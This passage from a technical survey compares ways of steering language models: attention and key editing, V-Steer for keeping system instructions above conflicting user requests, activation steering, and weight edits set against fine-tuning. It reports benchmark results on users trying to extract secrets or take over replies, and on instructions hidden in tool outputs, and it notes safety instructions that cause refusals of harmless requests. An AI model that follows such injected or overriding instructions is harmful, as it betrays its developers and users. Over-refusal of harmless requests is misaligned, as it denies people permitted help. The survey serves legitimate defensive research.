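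The activation methods apparently ran without the written instruction, while the attention methods depend on it. The comparison therefore doesn't test a prompt combined with a steering vector, although this combination did better than either alone in the original CAA study and in several later tests. On a second model, Gemma 7B, InstABoost again scored higher than the instruction alone on emotions (0.99 against 0.89) and personas (0.60 against 0.46).

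Guardieiro and colleagues also had a judge model score fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. At the strengths they selected, replies on the emotion tasks had an average fluency of 1.76 with the prompt alone, 1.81 with PASTA, 1.74 with InstABoost, 1.42 with SpotLight and 1.20 with the difference-in-means vector. They attribute the vector's poor score to the fact that adding it produces activations unlike any from real text. Attention steering only changes the proportions in which the model mixes information it has already computed.

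One example shows how the methods fail as the strength goes up. The instruction was to sound sad, and the question was "How do you define art?" With the vector at strength 0.4, the reply was on topic and reasonably fluent. At 0.6, it became a loop about loss, grief and sorrow, and scored 0 for both fluency and relevance. With SpotLight at a target of 0.2, the reply gave a definition with sighing throughout. At a target of 0.4, it contained only statements about being sad and scored 0 for relevance, though its grammar was still passable. InstABoost kept a relevance score of 2 even with a multiplier of 19.

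### Does SpotLight lose the user's question?

Guardieiro and colleagues present this as a general weakness of SpotLight and report a steep fall in relevance on two tasks as the target rises. Venkateswaran and Contractor, however, report that SpotLight preserves or improves quality. They compared steered replies with unsteered ones using a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. SpotLight's reply won between 49% and 58% of the comparisons on IFEval, ManyIFEval and ComplexBench, which tests more complex tasks.

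Most of the disagreement comes from the settings. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 0.1, while the sad reply that ignored art came from a target of 0.4. Guardieiro and colleagues chose SpotLight's setting for their main results from a lower range, 0.1 to 0.3. They also chose each method's strength by its success on the task, requiring a minimum level of fluency but not of relevance, which favors settings that make the model overdo the instruction.

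Kang and Kim's tests on Llama 3.1 8B show how much the target matters. Besides IFEval, they gave the model school-level maths problems and asked for the solution in JSON. PASTA appears here with its original $\alpha$ of 0.01 and with a gentler one of 0.1:

| Method | IFEval prompts (%) | Maths, correct format (%) | Maths, correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
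| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| PASTA, 0.01 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, 0.1 | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |

With SpotLight's target set to 0.3, the model does lose track of the question, and it gets fewer than half as many answers right. At 0.1, accuracy falls by four points. At that setting, a judge model rated the quality of replies to IFEval prompts at 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for unsteered replies. So both teams are roughly right about the settings they looked at, and the safe range is narrow. For the maths problems, a prompt with examples was the better choice because it improved both the format and the answers.

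Venkateswaran and Contractor's own results also support this. They told models to refuse questions on certain harmful topics and marked that instruction. Raising the target made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that only sounded harmful, such as a question about how to "blow up on social media". The reward model's preference may also partly reflect better compliance, because a reply that keeps to the requested format can win even if its content is slightly worse.

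The theory's explanation for over-focus is less certain. Under SpotLight's formula, the instruction's new share of attention never exceeds the target, so a target of 0.4 leaves at least 60% for everything else in any head it changes. InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 raises a share of 0.2 to 0.83, leaving only 17%, but its replies stayed relevant, so the amount of attention left for the question can't fully explain over-focus. A more likely cause is that SpotLight increases attention to the instruction in heads that normally ignore it and serve other functions. Zhang and colleagues gave the same explanation for the damage from steering the wrong heads.

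InstABoost can also make a model neglect the user's question. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks a model steered towards sadness for the world's longest river. With the instruction alone, the reply includes sobbing but names the Nile. The InstABoost reply, as far as the example shows it, mourns "all the things that have been lost" and doesn't name a river. Kang and Kim did not test InstABoost, so there is no independent check of how well models steered with it keep to the question on tasks that have a right answer.

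Kang and Kim's own method, DIRECTER, adjusts the steering strength at every token. It strengthens the stored keys of the instruction tokens, then accepts the steered model's top-ranked token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own top-ranked token. Otherwise it steers half as many layers and tries again, and if nothing passes, it uses the unsteered prediction. DIRECTER scored 78.8% on IFEval and kept 86.9% of the maths answers correct, at about 84% of the normal speed. Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight reversed much of the damage from their stronger settings.

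### The limits of amplification

Increasing attention to an instruction helps only if the model knows how to follow it. On ComplexBench, SpotLight improved compliance most for instructions about structure, such as templates and punctuation, and did nothing for instructions to be helpful or supportive. In Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, accuracy on trivia questions was 52% without an instruction to answer correctly, with one, and with that instruction boosted. They caution that all their instructions were short and simple, and that boosting might not work the same way for longer or more abstract ones.

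Attention steering needs an instruction in the prompt, while activation steering can work without one. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes attention steering as controlling where the model looks and activation steering as changing what it knows. This overstates what activation steering does, since a steering vector mostly draws on what the model has already learned.

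Attention steering also needs someone to mark the instructions in the prompt. In the benchmarks, a language model had already moved them into a list, whereas real users mix them into the request. Marking them precisely may matter less than expected, at least for DIRECTER. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score (the average of the per-prompt and per-instruction scores) from 77.5% to 81.8% with the right tokens marked, and to 79.2% with tokens picked at random from the prompt. The random result varied by about a point, but it suggests that part of the gain has little to do with emphasising the instruction.

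PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost only use attention multipliers of 1 or more, so they cannot make a model follow an instruction less closely than it would by default. *The Safety Operator* (2026) criticises them for this, because a safety instruction that causes refusals of harmless requests sometimes needs less influence. The same formula could reduce that influence with a multiplier below 1. For example, a multiplier of 0.2 would lower an instruction's share of attention from 0.2 to about 0.05.

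## Keeping system instructions above conflicting user requests

Reducing the influence of one instruction can help when two instructions in a prompt conflict. For example, a developer's system message might tell a model to answer only in English, while the user asks for an answer only in French. Model developers usually intend the system message to take priority over the user's message, and the user's message over text that a tool returns, such as a web page. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and models often violate it. V-Steer, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, enforces the hierarchy during generation by amplifying the system instruction and weakening the user's conflicting one.

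### How often models obey the wrong instruction

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, built 1,200 test prompts from 100 tasks and six pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to write in English or French, in capitals or lowercase, or in at least 300 words or fewer than 50. Given only one of the two instructions, Llama 3.1 8B followed it in 80.3% of cases. When the system message contained one instruction and the user's message contained its opposite, the model followed the system message in only 6.8% of cases. GPT-4o followed the system message most often of the six models tested on these conflicting prompts, in 47.0% of cases.

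*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 such pairs. The models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B again had the lowest rate. It followed an instruction less often when that instruction was in the system message than when both instructions were in the user's message.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on direct conflicts between system and user instructions. GPT 5.4 complied with the system message in 98.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1%, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model, in 95.6%. Firmer wording in the system message, including an order to ignore attempts to override it, raised the average over all 32 from 78.3% to 93.2%. V-Steer was tested on older models, so a developer who can switch to a newer one may not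 need it.

### Finding the heads that favour the user

V-Steer starts with the pass over the prompt that fills the KV cache, which has to run anyway. This pass also scores every possible first token of the reply. In the example, the top-scoring token might be "Je", the start of a French sentence. V-Steer then calculates how much each instruction contributed to that token's score through each attention head.

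Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the score splits into separate contributions. With $u$ as the token's unembedding vector, the contribution of an instruction span $S$ through one head is

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_j\,(u \cdot W v_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight that the last prompt token gives to token $j$, $v_j$ is that token's value, and $W$ converts the head's output to the width of the residual stream. This technique, direct logit attribution, is approximate. It leaves out a normalisation step and anything later layers do with the head's output.

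V-Steer selects an attention head when the user's instruction contributes more to "Je" through that head than the system instruction does, by more than a small margin. In the selected heads, it multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its reply using the edited cache. PASTA needs a long search to choose its heads, whereas V-Steer chooses them separately for each prompt.

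### Scaling a value instead of an attention weight

A head's output is a sum of values weighted by attention, so multiplying the value of token $j$ by $m_j$ has the same effect on the output as multiplying its attention weight:

$$\sum_j a_j\,(m_j v_j) = \sum_j (a_j m_j)\,v_j$$

The difference is that attention steering rescales the weights so that they still sum to 1, and V-Steer does not. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the system instruction, 30% to the user's instruction and 50% to everything else, including the task itself. With V-Steer's two multipliers, the effective weights are:

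| Part of the prompt | Before | Scaling values | Scaling attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| User's instruction | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Total | 1 | 1.275 | 1 |

Attention steering cuts the task's contribution by about a fifth, whereas scaling the values does not change it, which may help a model keep to the user's question. However, scaling the values means the weights no longer sum to 1, so the head's output can be larger than any it would normally produce.

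In Zeng and colleagues' tests, attention steering followed the system message in 58% to 79% of cases, below V-Steer in every setting.

### Results on direct conflicts

These are the percentages of replies that followed the system instruction in the simpler prompts from *Control Illusion*. The first column of figures shows how often each model followed a single instruction with nothing to contradict it:

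| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Emphatic prompt | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 83.2 |

V-Steer restores most of the performance that the models lose when instructions conflict, and Llama 3.1 8B slightly exceeds its performance without a conflict. The best result came from a layout in which both messages also repeat the task, where V-Steer raised the 70B model from 4.9% to 92.0%. In the plainer layout, V-Steer reached 83.2%, compared with 31.7% for the emphatic prompt.

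That prompt only adds "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message. Zeng and colleagues found that the extra sentence hardly changed which heads favoured the user, which may be why it helped so little. But the prompt is a weak baseline, because firmer wording helped a lot in McCauley and colleagues' tests of newer models.

V-Steer can also work against a hierarchy, because it amplifies whichever span the developer marks. In another test, the user's message contained one instruction from a chief executive and a contradictory one from an intern. Llama 3.1 8B followed the executive in 42.1% of cases, which fell to 14.9% when V-Steer amplified the intern's instruction.

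### A steering vector for the same problem

Activation steering has had less success so far. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations could predict, before the reply began, whether the model would follow the system or the user. The probe's accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally, was 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier based only on which instructions and wording the prompt used.

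They then trained separate probes on four conflicts, such as JSON against plain text and past against present tense, and averaged the probes' directions into one steering vector. Adding it at layer 12 raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only replies that were not refusals or repetitive text. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6%, another case in which a direction useful for detection worked poorly for steering.

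The vector has an advantage over V-Steer because it needs no marked spans. But it was tested on the same four conflicts that supplied the probes. Each conflict was tested both ways round, and the vector had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements. Some successes were also doubtful. In one case, the system instruction was to use the present tense and the user's was to use the past, but the steered reply, about saving money, switched to the future: "You will not be able to cook meals from scratch". The checking program accepted the reply because it contained no past-tense verbs.

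### Comparison with models trained for the hierarchy

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of conflicts. Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with such models on IHEval, a benchmark with more realistic conflicts. Its rule tests resemble the ones above. In its task tests the user's message contains a competing task, and in its safety tests the user tries to extract a secret or take control of the reply. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

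| Method | Rules | Tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or training | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| V-Steer | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| V-Steer and a prompt stating the hierarchy | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuning on conflicts with real system prompts | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning on conflicts that a program can check | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |

V-Steer did best on rules, but training was far ahead on safety. The steered model was especially bad at keeping secrets, and its score there rose only from 11.3 to 19.4. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to withhold information instead of following a specific constraint. Amplifying "do not reveal the code" may also amplify the code itself if both are in the same system message.

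They also compared overall scores with HieraCRO, a method that trains a model on preferences between better and worse replies to conflicting instructions:

| Model | HieraCRO | V-Steer | V-Steer and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5 | 38.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 |

When combined with the prompt, V-Steer scored higher than the trained versions of three of the four models, but by less than two points each time. Without the prompt, it scored higher on only one. This is a good result for a method that needs no training, although V-Steer needs someone to mark the conflicting text and the trained models don't.

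Neither result shows much about instructions hidden in tool outputs, the usual route for attacks on AI agents. V-Steer with Llama 3.1 8B scored 0 on IHEval's test of such instructions, and 11 with the prompt added. But the unsteered model also scored 0 when the instructions were consistent with each other, so it had trouble with the test's format as well as with the conflict.

### Why editing attention slows a model down

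A graphics processor has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Simple attention code writes every attention weight to the slow memory and reads it back. A prompt of 4,362 tokens has about 19 million pairs of tokens, and each pair has a weight in every head of every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the processor then spends most of its time moving data instead of calculating.

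Most fast software now uses some version of FlashAttention, which avoids this by processing the tokens in blocks that fit in the fast memory. It keeps a running maximum and sum for the softmax and writes out only the finished result. The output is the same, and *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it runs two to three times as fast as standard code.

Attention steering therefore usually has to use the slower code, which accounts for most of the 2.4-fold slowdown that Zeng and colleagues measured. V-Steer added only about 1% to the time per token. It needs attention weights only once, to choose its heads, and the edited values then stay in the cache for the whole reply.

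Custom code could remove some of this slowdown by applying InstABoost's fixed boost inside each block. SpotLight would be harder to adapt because the span's total share of attention must be computed before its multiplier can be set.

### SEKA edits the keys

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, from March 2026, introduced another way to keep the fast code. Its method, SEKA (spectral editing key amplification), changes the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes any attention scores. In simplified form:

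$$k_j \rightarrow k_j + gPk_j, \qquad s_{ij} \rightarrow s_{ij} + g\,\frac{q_i \cdot Pk_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a key that lies along certain learned directions, and $g$ is the steering strength. To learn these directions, the researchers recorded the keys of the same words in a passage twice, once after a question the passage answers and once after an irrelevant question. SEKA steers only the heads whose keys differ enough between the two cases. Unlike a constant added to every score, the boost depends on the query $q_i$, so a marked token gains more attention from some tokens than from others.

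*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* compares SEKA with PASTA on Qwen3 8B. The accuracy tests ask the model to prefer a new fact to an old one, and to name a person's occupation from a biography. The speed test used long prompts, and the memory figures are for ten prompts at once:

| Method | New fact (%) | Occupation (%) | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
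| No steering | 39.0 | 76.1 | 0.55 | 27.6 |
| Asterisks around the text | 56.2 | 80.6 | – | – |
| PASTA | 92.7 | 86.3 | 1.58 | 50.8 |
| SEKA | 99.1 | 88.7 | 0.58 | 27.7 |

SEKA was more accurate than PASTA on both tasks and added 0.03 seconds, while PASTA added about a second. PASTA did slightly better on a third task, rewriting pronouns. A version of SEKA that adapts its directions to each prompt had similar accuracy on this model but took 0.82 seconds and much more memory.

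SEKA is fast, but with some loss of quality. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it lowered the fluency score of Qwen3 4B from 4.64 to 3.68 on the occupation task. The paper's own method learns directions from the difference between relevant and irrelevant questions, and weights attention heads instead of switching them on or off. It kept fluency at 4.13 with slightly higher accuracy, but took about a quarter longer than running the model without steering.

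Ge and colleagues also tried editing values alone, which raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 12.6 for keys. V-Steer's large gains from values don't necessarily contradict this, because V-Steer scales the whole value instead of a part of it and also weakens a competing instruction. None of these papers tests SEKA on conflicts between system and user, so it isn't clear which method would do better there.

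### Someone has to mark the conflict

V-Steer's main results depend on knowing exactly which words conflict. A program could find those words in the benchmarks because the researchers had inserted them. Zeng and colleagues tested several other ways to find them on Llama 3.1 8B. Having another language model identify the two instructions worked nearly as well when its prompt included an example. Grouping attention heads by where they attend, and using those groups to locate the conflicting text, reached only 34.2%.

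The simplest substitute for steering exact spans is to amplify the whole system message and weaken the whole user message. This reached 82.9% on the simple prompts but only 49.0% on longer ones in which both messages repeated the task. Steering exact spans gave 79.2% on those longer prompts. Weakening the whole user message also weakens the user's question, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. Multiplying the user's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 kept MMLU accuracy at 64.2%, with obedience to the system message at 60.6%.

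A developer would also want to check that the system and user instructions conflict before applying V-Steer. When they agreed in IHEval, V-Steer lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by two points and its scores on the two safety tests by about eight. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model check whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction and quote the offending part. The quote could supply V-Steer's spans, but getting it would require another model call.

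But a program that can quote the conflicting user instruction could also delete it. Judging by the "no conflict" column above, Llama 3.1 8B would then follow the system message about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% with V-Steer, and deletion doesn't require access to the model's internals. Steering makes more sense when the conflict is partial and the developer wants to keep some of both instructions, for example when the system message asks for a technical explanation and the user asks for a simple one.

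Choosing heads from the first output token is another weakness. The first word is good evidence of whether a reply will be in French, as when it is "Je", but poor evidence of whether an essay will run to 300 words. Two conflicting instructions may even lead to the same first word.

The ablations suggest that this matters less than one might expect. Steering every head of Llama 3.1 8B gave 83.9%, about the same as steering the selected ones, so including some unnecessary heads does little harm to obedience. Steering every head also raised the share of replies that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. Missing the right heads is more serious, since steering a random half gave 58.6% and steering the heads that V-Steer had rejected gave 5.4%. These averages cover all six kinds of instruction, so they could still hide poor choices of heads for instructions that take effect late in a reply,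 such as length limits.

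## A weight edit that works like steering, and the comparison with fine-tuning

A developer can make some kinds of steering permanent by writing them into a model's weights. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had greatly improved a small model's mathematics by editing its weights without training it. Other researchers soon showed that the edit was a form of activation steering, and that a few minutes of fine-tuning could fix much of the fault that the edit had corrected.

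### How Astra stopped Qwen repeating itself

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. This small open model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and it tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines. It hit the 32,768-token limit on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

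*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra computed a loop direction $u$ for Qwen, using much the same method as CAA. Astra wrote four contrastive pairs of short texts, in which one text contained useful reasoning and the other repeated that reasoning in a loop. It then ran the texts through Qwen, recorded the activations at one layer, took the difference in means and scaled it to length 1.

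Astra then edited the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19. The last step of each block multiplies 3,584 intermediate values, $h$, by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. The result is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, and each column $w_j$ points partly along $u$. Astra changed the columns by

$$w_j \;\rightarrow\; w_j - \alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the column no longer has any component along the loop direction. At $\alpha = 6$ a component of $a$ becomes $-5a$, so the column now pushes away from looping whenever the model uses it. Astra found the strength by trial and error, with a fresh batch of training problems for each setting:

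| Columns edited in layers 15 and 19 | Strength α | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9 |
| All | 1 | 33 |
| All | 2 | 43 |
| All | 3 | 48 |
| 64 per layer | 6 | 55 |

An edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%. The final edit used the settings in the last row, on the columns that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text. It changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model:

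| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

### Why the edit is a kind of steering

The simplest link between steering and weights is the bias, where Inference-Time Intervention can store its constant shift. If a layer with bias $b$ computes $Wh + b$, then adding a steering vector gives

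$$(Wh + b) + \alpha v = Wh + (b + \alpha v)$$

The developer can store $b + \alpha v$ in place of $b$ and get the same output with no extra code at generation time.

A push whose strength depends on the activation needs a change to the matrix instead. Let $y = Wh$ be the block's output, and suppose the developer adds the direction $u$ with strength $s\cdot y$, where $s$ is a vector that measures how much steering the token should get. Then

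$$y + u\,(s\cdot y) = (I + us^{\top})\,y = (I + us^{\top})\,W\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $us^{\top}$ is a matrix whose columns are all multiples of $u$. Steering the output is therefore the same as multiplying $W$ by $(I + us^{\top})$. This changes the weights by $us^{\top}W$, which has rank one, meaning that each column of $W$ changes by a multiple of $u$.

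Editing every column, as Astra did at first, is the case $s = -\alpha u$. The final edit left most columns alone, so it doesn't quite fit this form, but it still has rank one:

$$(W + uv^{\top})\,h = Wh + (v\cdot h)\,u$$

The vector $v$ has one entry for each column and is zero for unchanged columns. If $v\cdot h$ is −3 for a token, the edited block adds $-3u$ to the residual stream. If $v\cdot h$ is 0, the block works as before. One direction of 1,024 numbers and 128 multipliers describe all 131,072 weight changes. PSR, the method that imitates prompts, makes nearly the same edit but applies no push to tokens below a threshold.

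Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, use this equivalence to argue that Astra combined known steering techniques with synthetic data, as a clever researcher might, rather than discovering a new way of editing weights. They kept the direction $u$ but trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength, which improved on Astra's edit. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real reasoning did.

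Barry's results also agree on the second matter, though the gap is smaller. Choosing $v$ took Astra about eight hours. Barry used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest $v$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ and barely moves productive ones, which took about a minute per solution. With only eight columns per layer and Astra's direction, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same tests. With a direction from Qwen's real reasoning, it scored 47.8%.

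### What the Astra result proves

Takehi and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights, and they predict that such models will soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about them. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the paper uses one name for two different techniques. With some tiny networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, Astra worked from the raw numbers alone. For example, it saw a single recorded failure of a network that drove a simulated car, and repaired it. With Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. Wang and colleagues add that Astra's instructions had mentioned looping as a possible issue.

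Honnibal's objection seems right about Qwen. The small networks are better evidence for the original claim. Even so, an AI system did competent steering research in about ten hours, with little help beyond that hint.

The sixfold gain in mathematics is also less impressive than it sounds. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% at the same token limit with thinking mode off, which is Qwen's default. The edit brought thinking mode up to roughly the level of non-thinking mode, which the developers recommend. The direction removed an obstacle that kept Qwen from using its ability. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops and had no such obstacle, so Astra's edits raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

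The original experiment had no comparison with ordinary training. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) added one by fine-tuning between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. Syed chose the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would help most. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%.

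These tiny fine-tunes also resemble steering. Qwen has no bias terms, but each of its first three layers has a channel whose value hardly changes from token to token, and the largest gradients were concentrated in these channels. If a channel's value is always about $c$, adding $v/c$ to its column in the weight matrix adds about $v$ to the matrix's output for every token, so the column can serve as a bias. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the original model, which matched the accuracy of editing only those channels.

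Astra's edit still did better in Syed's tests when Qwen had a limit of 32,768 tokens, scoring 52.1% compared with about 45.6% for the full-strength fine-tunes. The fine-tunes were ahead at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, and at 4,000 they scored 39.5% compared with 6.7% for the edit.

Writing a steering vector into the weights lets the edited model run at normal speed in any software, including programs such as vLLM that restrict access to activations. But the edit applies to every request, so a developer who wants to turn it off for some users has to load another copy of the weights or undo the change each time.

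### What needs more than one direction

A rank-one edit can only move a block's output along $u$, by an amount that is linear in $h$. If that amount is zero when either of two features is active alone, it is also zero when both are active together. So the edit could not make a model answer formally only when a message is both from a customer and about money, unless one of the intermediate values already responds to that combination.

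Fine-tuning has no such limit. A rank-8 LoRA correction has eight output directions in each matrix it changes, and the input sets the strength of each direction separately. Full fine-tuning can change every output direction. Training the earlier matrices of a feed-forward block can create intermediate values that respond to new combinations of inputs, and training the query and key matrices can make an attention head attend to a different kind of token. A steering vector also affects later queries and keys, since the model computes them from the steered activation, but it leaves the matrices that compute them unchanged.

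The difference is clearest when adding new knowledge. A rank-one edit could in principle store one new association, such as a person's new job, if $v$ responds to that person's name and $u$ pushes the output toward the job. Storing the different jobs of a thousand people would require many different directions.

But many tasks don't need this much flexibility. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one constant vector per layer by reinforcement learning. The model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a program rewards the correct ones, and training adjusts only the vectors, not the original weights, to make rewarded solutions more likely. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, this means training 131,072 numbers, compared with several billion original weights.

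The vectors matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH with four base models, and in several cases beat it. Sinii and colleagues take this as support for the view that reinforcement learning on such problems mostly strengthens reasoning the model could already do. A constant vector has very little room to store a new method of solving equations, so the result is reasonable evidence for that view on these models and tests. Longer training on harder problems may still add something new.

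Part of the effect may be superficial. In the follow-up *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), the last layer's vector mainly affected the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. An answer that begins "Step 1" is likely to continue with the working written out.

### Logic against belief

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) directly compared steering, fine-tuning and prompting in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Models often judge instead by whether the conclusion is true in the real world. They accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", which is invalid, and reject valid arguments with false conclusions, such as that dolphins live in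 the desert.

The steering method starts from the same arguments with letters in place of the words, such as "All X need Y". Without real-world content, belief can't interfere. For each of several middle layers, Maraia and colleagues trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to take the activation at the end of a normal syllogism and predict the activation $\hat x$ that an abstract one would produce. The program runs the model once to get this prediction, then a second time with the prediction blended in:

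$$x_t \;\rightarrow\; (1-\alpha_t)\,x_t + \alpha_t\,\hat x$$

The strength $\alpha_t$ grows from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum at the end. Unlike CAA's vector, the target is different for every input.

The score lowers a model's accuracy in proportion to its bias:

$$\text{BPA} = \text{accuracy}\times(1-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. A model with 95% accuracy when they agree, 85% when they conflict and 90% overall would score 81%.

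Fine-tuning used PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, and the prompt asked for chain of thought, meaning reasoning written out before the answer. The Abstractors were trained only on English. These are average scores for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, the three models with results for every method and language group:

| Language | Unmodified | Chain of thought | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
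| English | 44.3 | 62.0 | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| Six widely used languages | 38.9 | 50.1 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 49.9 | 52.9 | 63.8 | 66.9 |

Steering and fine-tuning scored about the same, and both scored far higher than chain of thought. Steering leads in English only because of Mistral, where it scored 96.1 and fine-tuning scored 88.1. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the other two models. Outside English, the paper's averages put steering a little ahead, but they cover six models for steering and only three for fine-tuning. On the three models tested with both methods, fine-tuning leads by 1.9 and 3.2 points.

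The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare steering with training, because both methods involve training on the English syllogisms. The Abstractors even learn from the correct answers, since their training pulls the prediction for a valid argument towards the activation of a valid abstract argument and away from that of an invalid one. An Abstractor may therefore learn to classify arguments as valid or invalid and pass the answer to the model, instead of helping the model reason without the influence of belief. The result shows that a trained intervention can match a light form of fine-tuning on a narrow task, but it is little evidence about vectors made by averaging.

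### Whether steering and fine-tuning add up

A developer can combine steering with fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues applied CAA to versions of Llama 2 that they had first fine-tuned on the same kind of multiple-choice questions, and they describe CAA as effective "over and on top of" fine-tuning. In their forum post on the method, they went further and suggested that combining steering, fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt could give the full benefits of all three. Their main example in the post was sycophancy, but the paper's vectors for sycophancy were among its least reliable.

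In Syed's tests on Qwen, two edits complemented each other, but their gains didn't fully add up. Astra's edit alone scored 52.1%, and a fine-tuned edit at half strength scored 46.7%. Together they scored 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. The unedited model scores about 8%, so the combination would have reached about 91% if the gains had added up. It scored lower because both edits help Qwen finish its reasoning, and some problems can be solved with either one.

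Percentages are an awkward scale for this question because no score can pass 100%. A vector may seem to do less for a fine-tuned model only because the model already shows most of the behaviour. On the log-odds scale that Bigelow and colleagues used for prompts and steering, going from 50% to 73% is as large a step as going from 73% to 88%. A fair test would measure log-odds and use a model that has been fine-tuned well, since steering can easily improve one that hasn't had enough training.

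Another option is to carry the idea of a contrastive pair over to the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a model twice, once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite. With $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ as the weights of the two versions and $\theta$ as the original weights, the steered model has

$$\theta + \alpha\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

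Anything the two training runs share, such as the data format, tends to cancel out, as the shared part of two prompts does in CAA. The method modified traits such as sycophancy, and its effects often generalised further than those of activation steering. It requires two training runs, but each can be small, and the strength of the edit can be adjusted afterwards.

### Steering towards a bad trait during training

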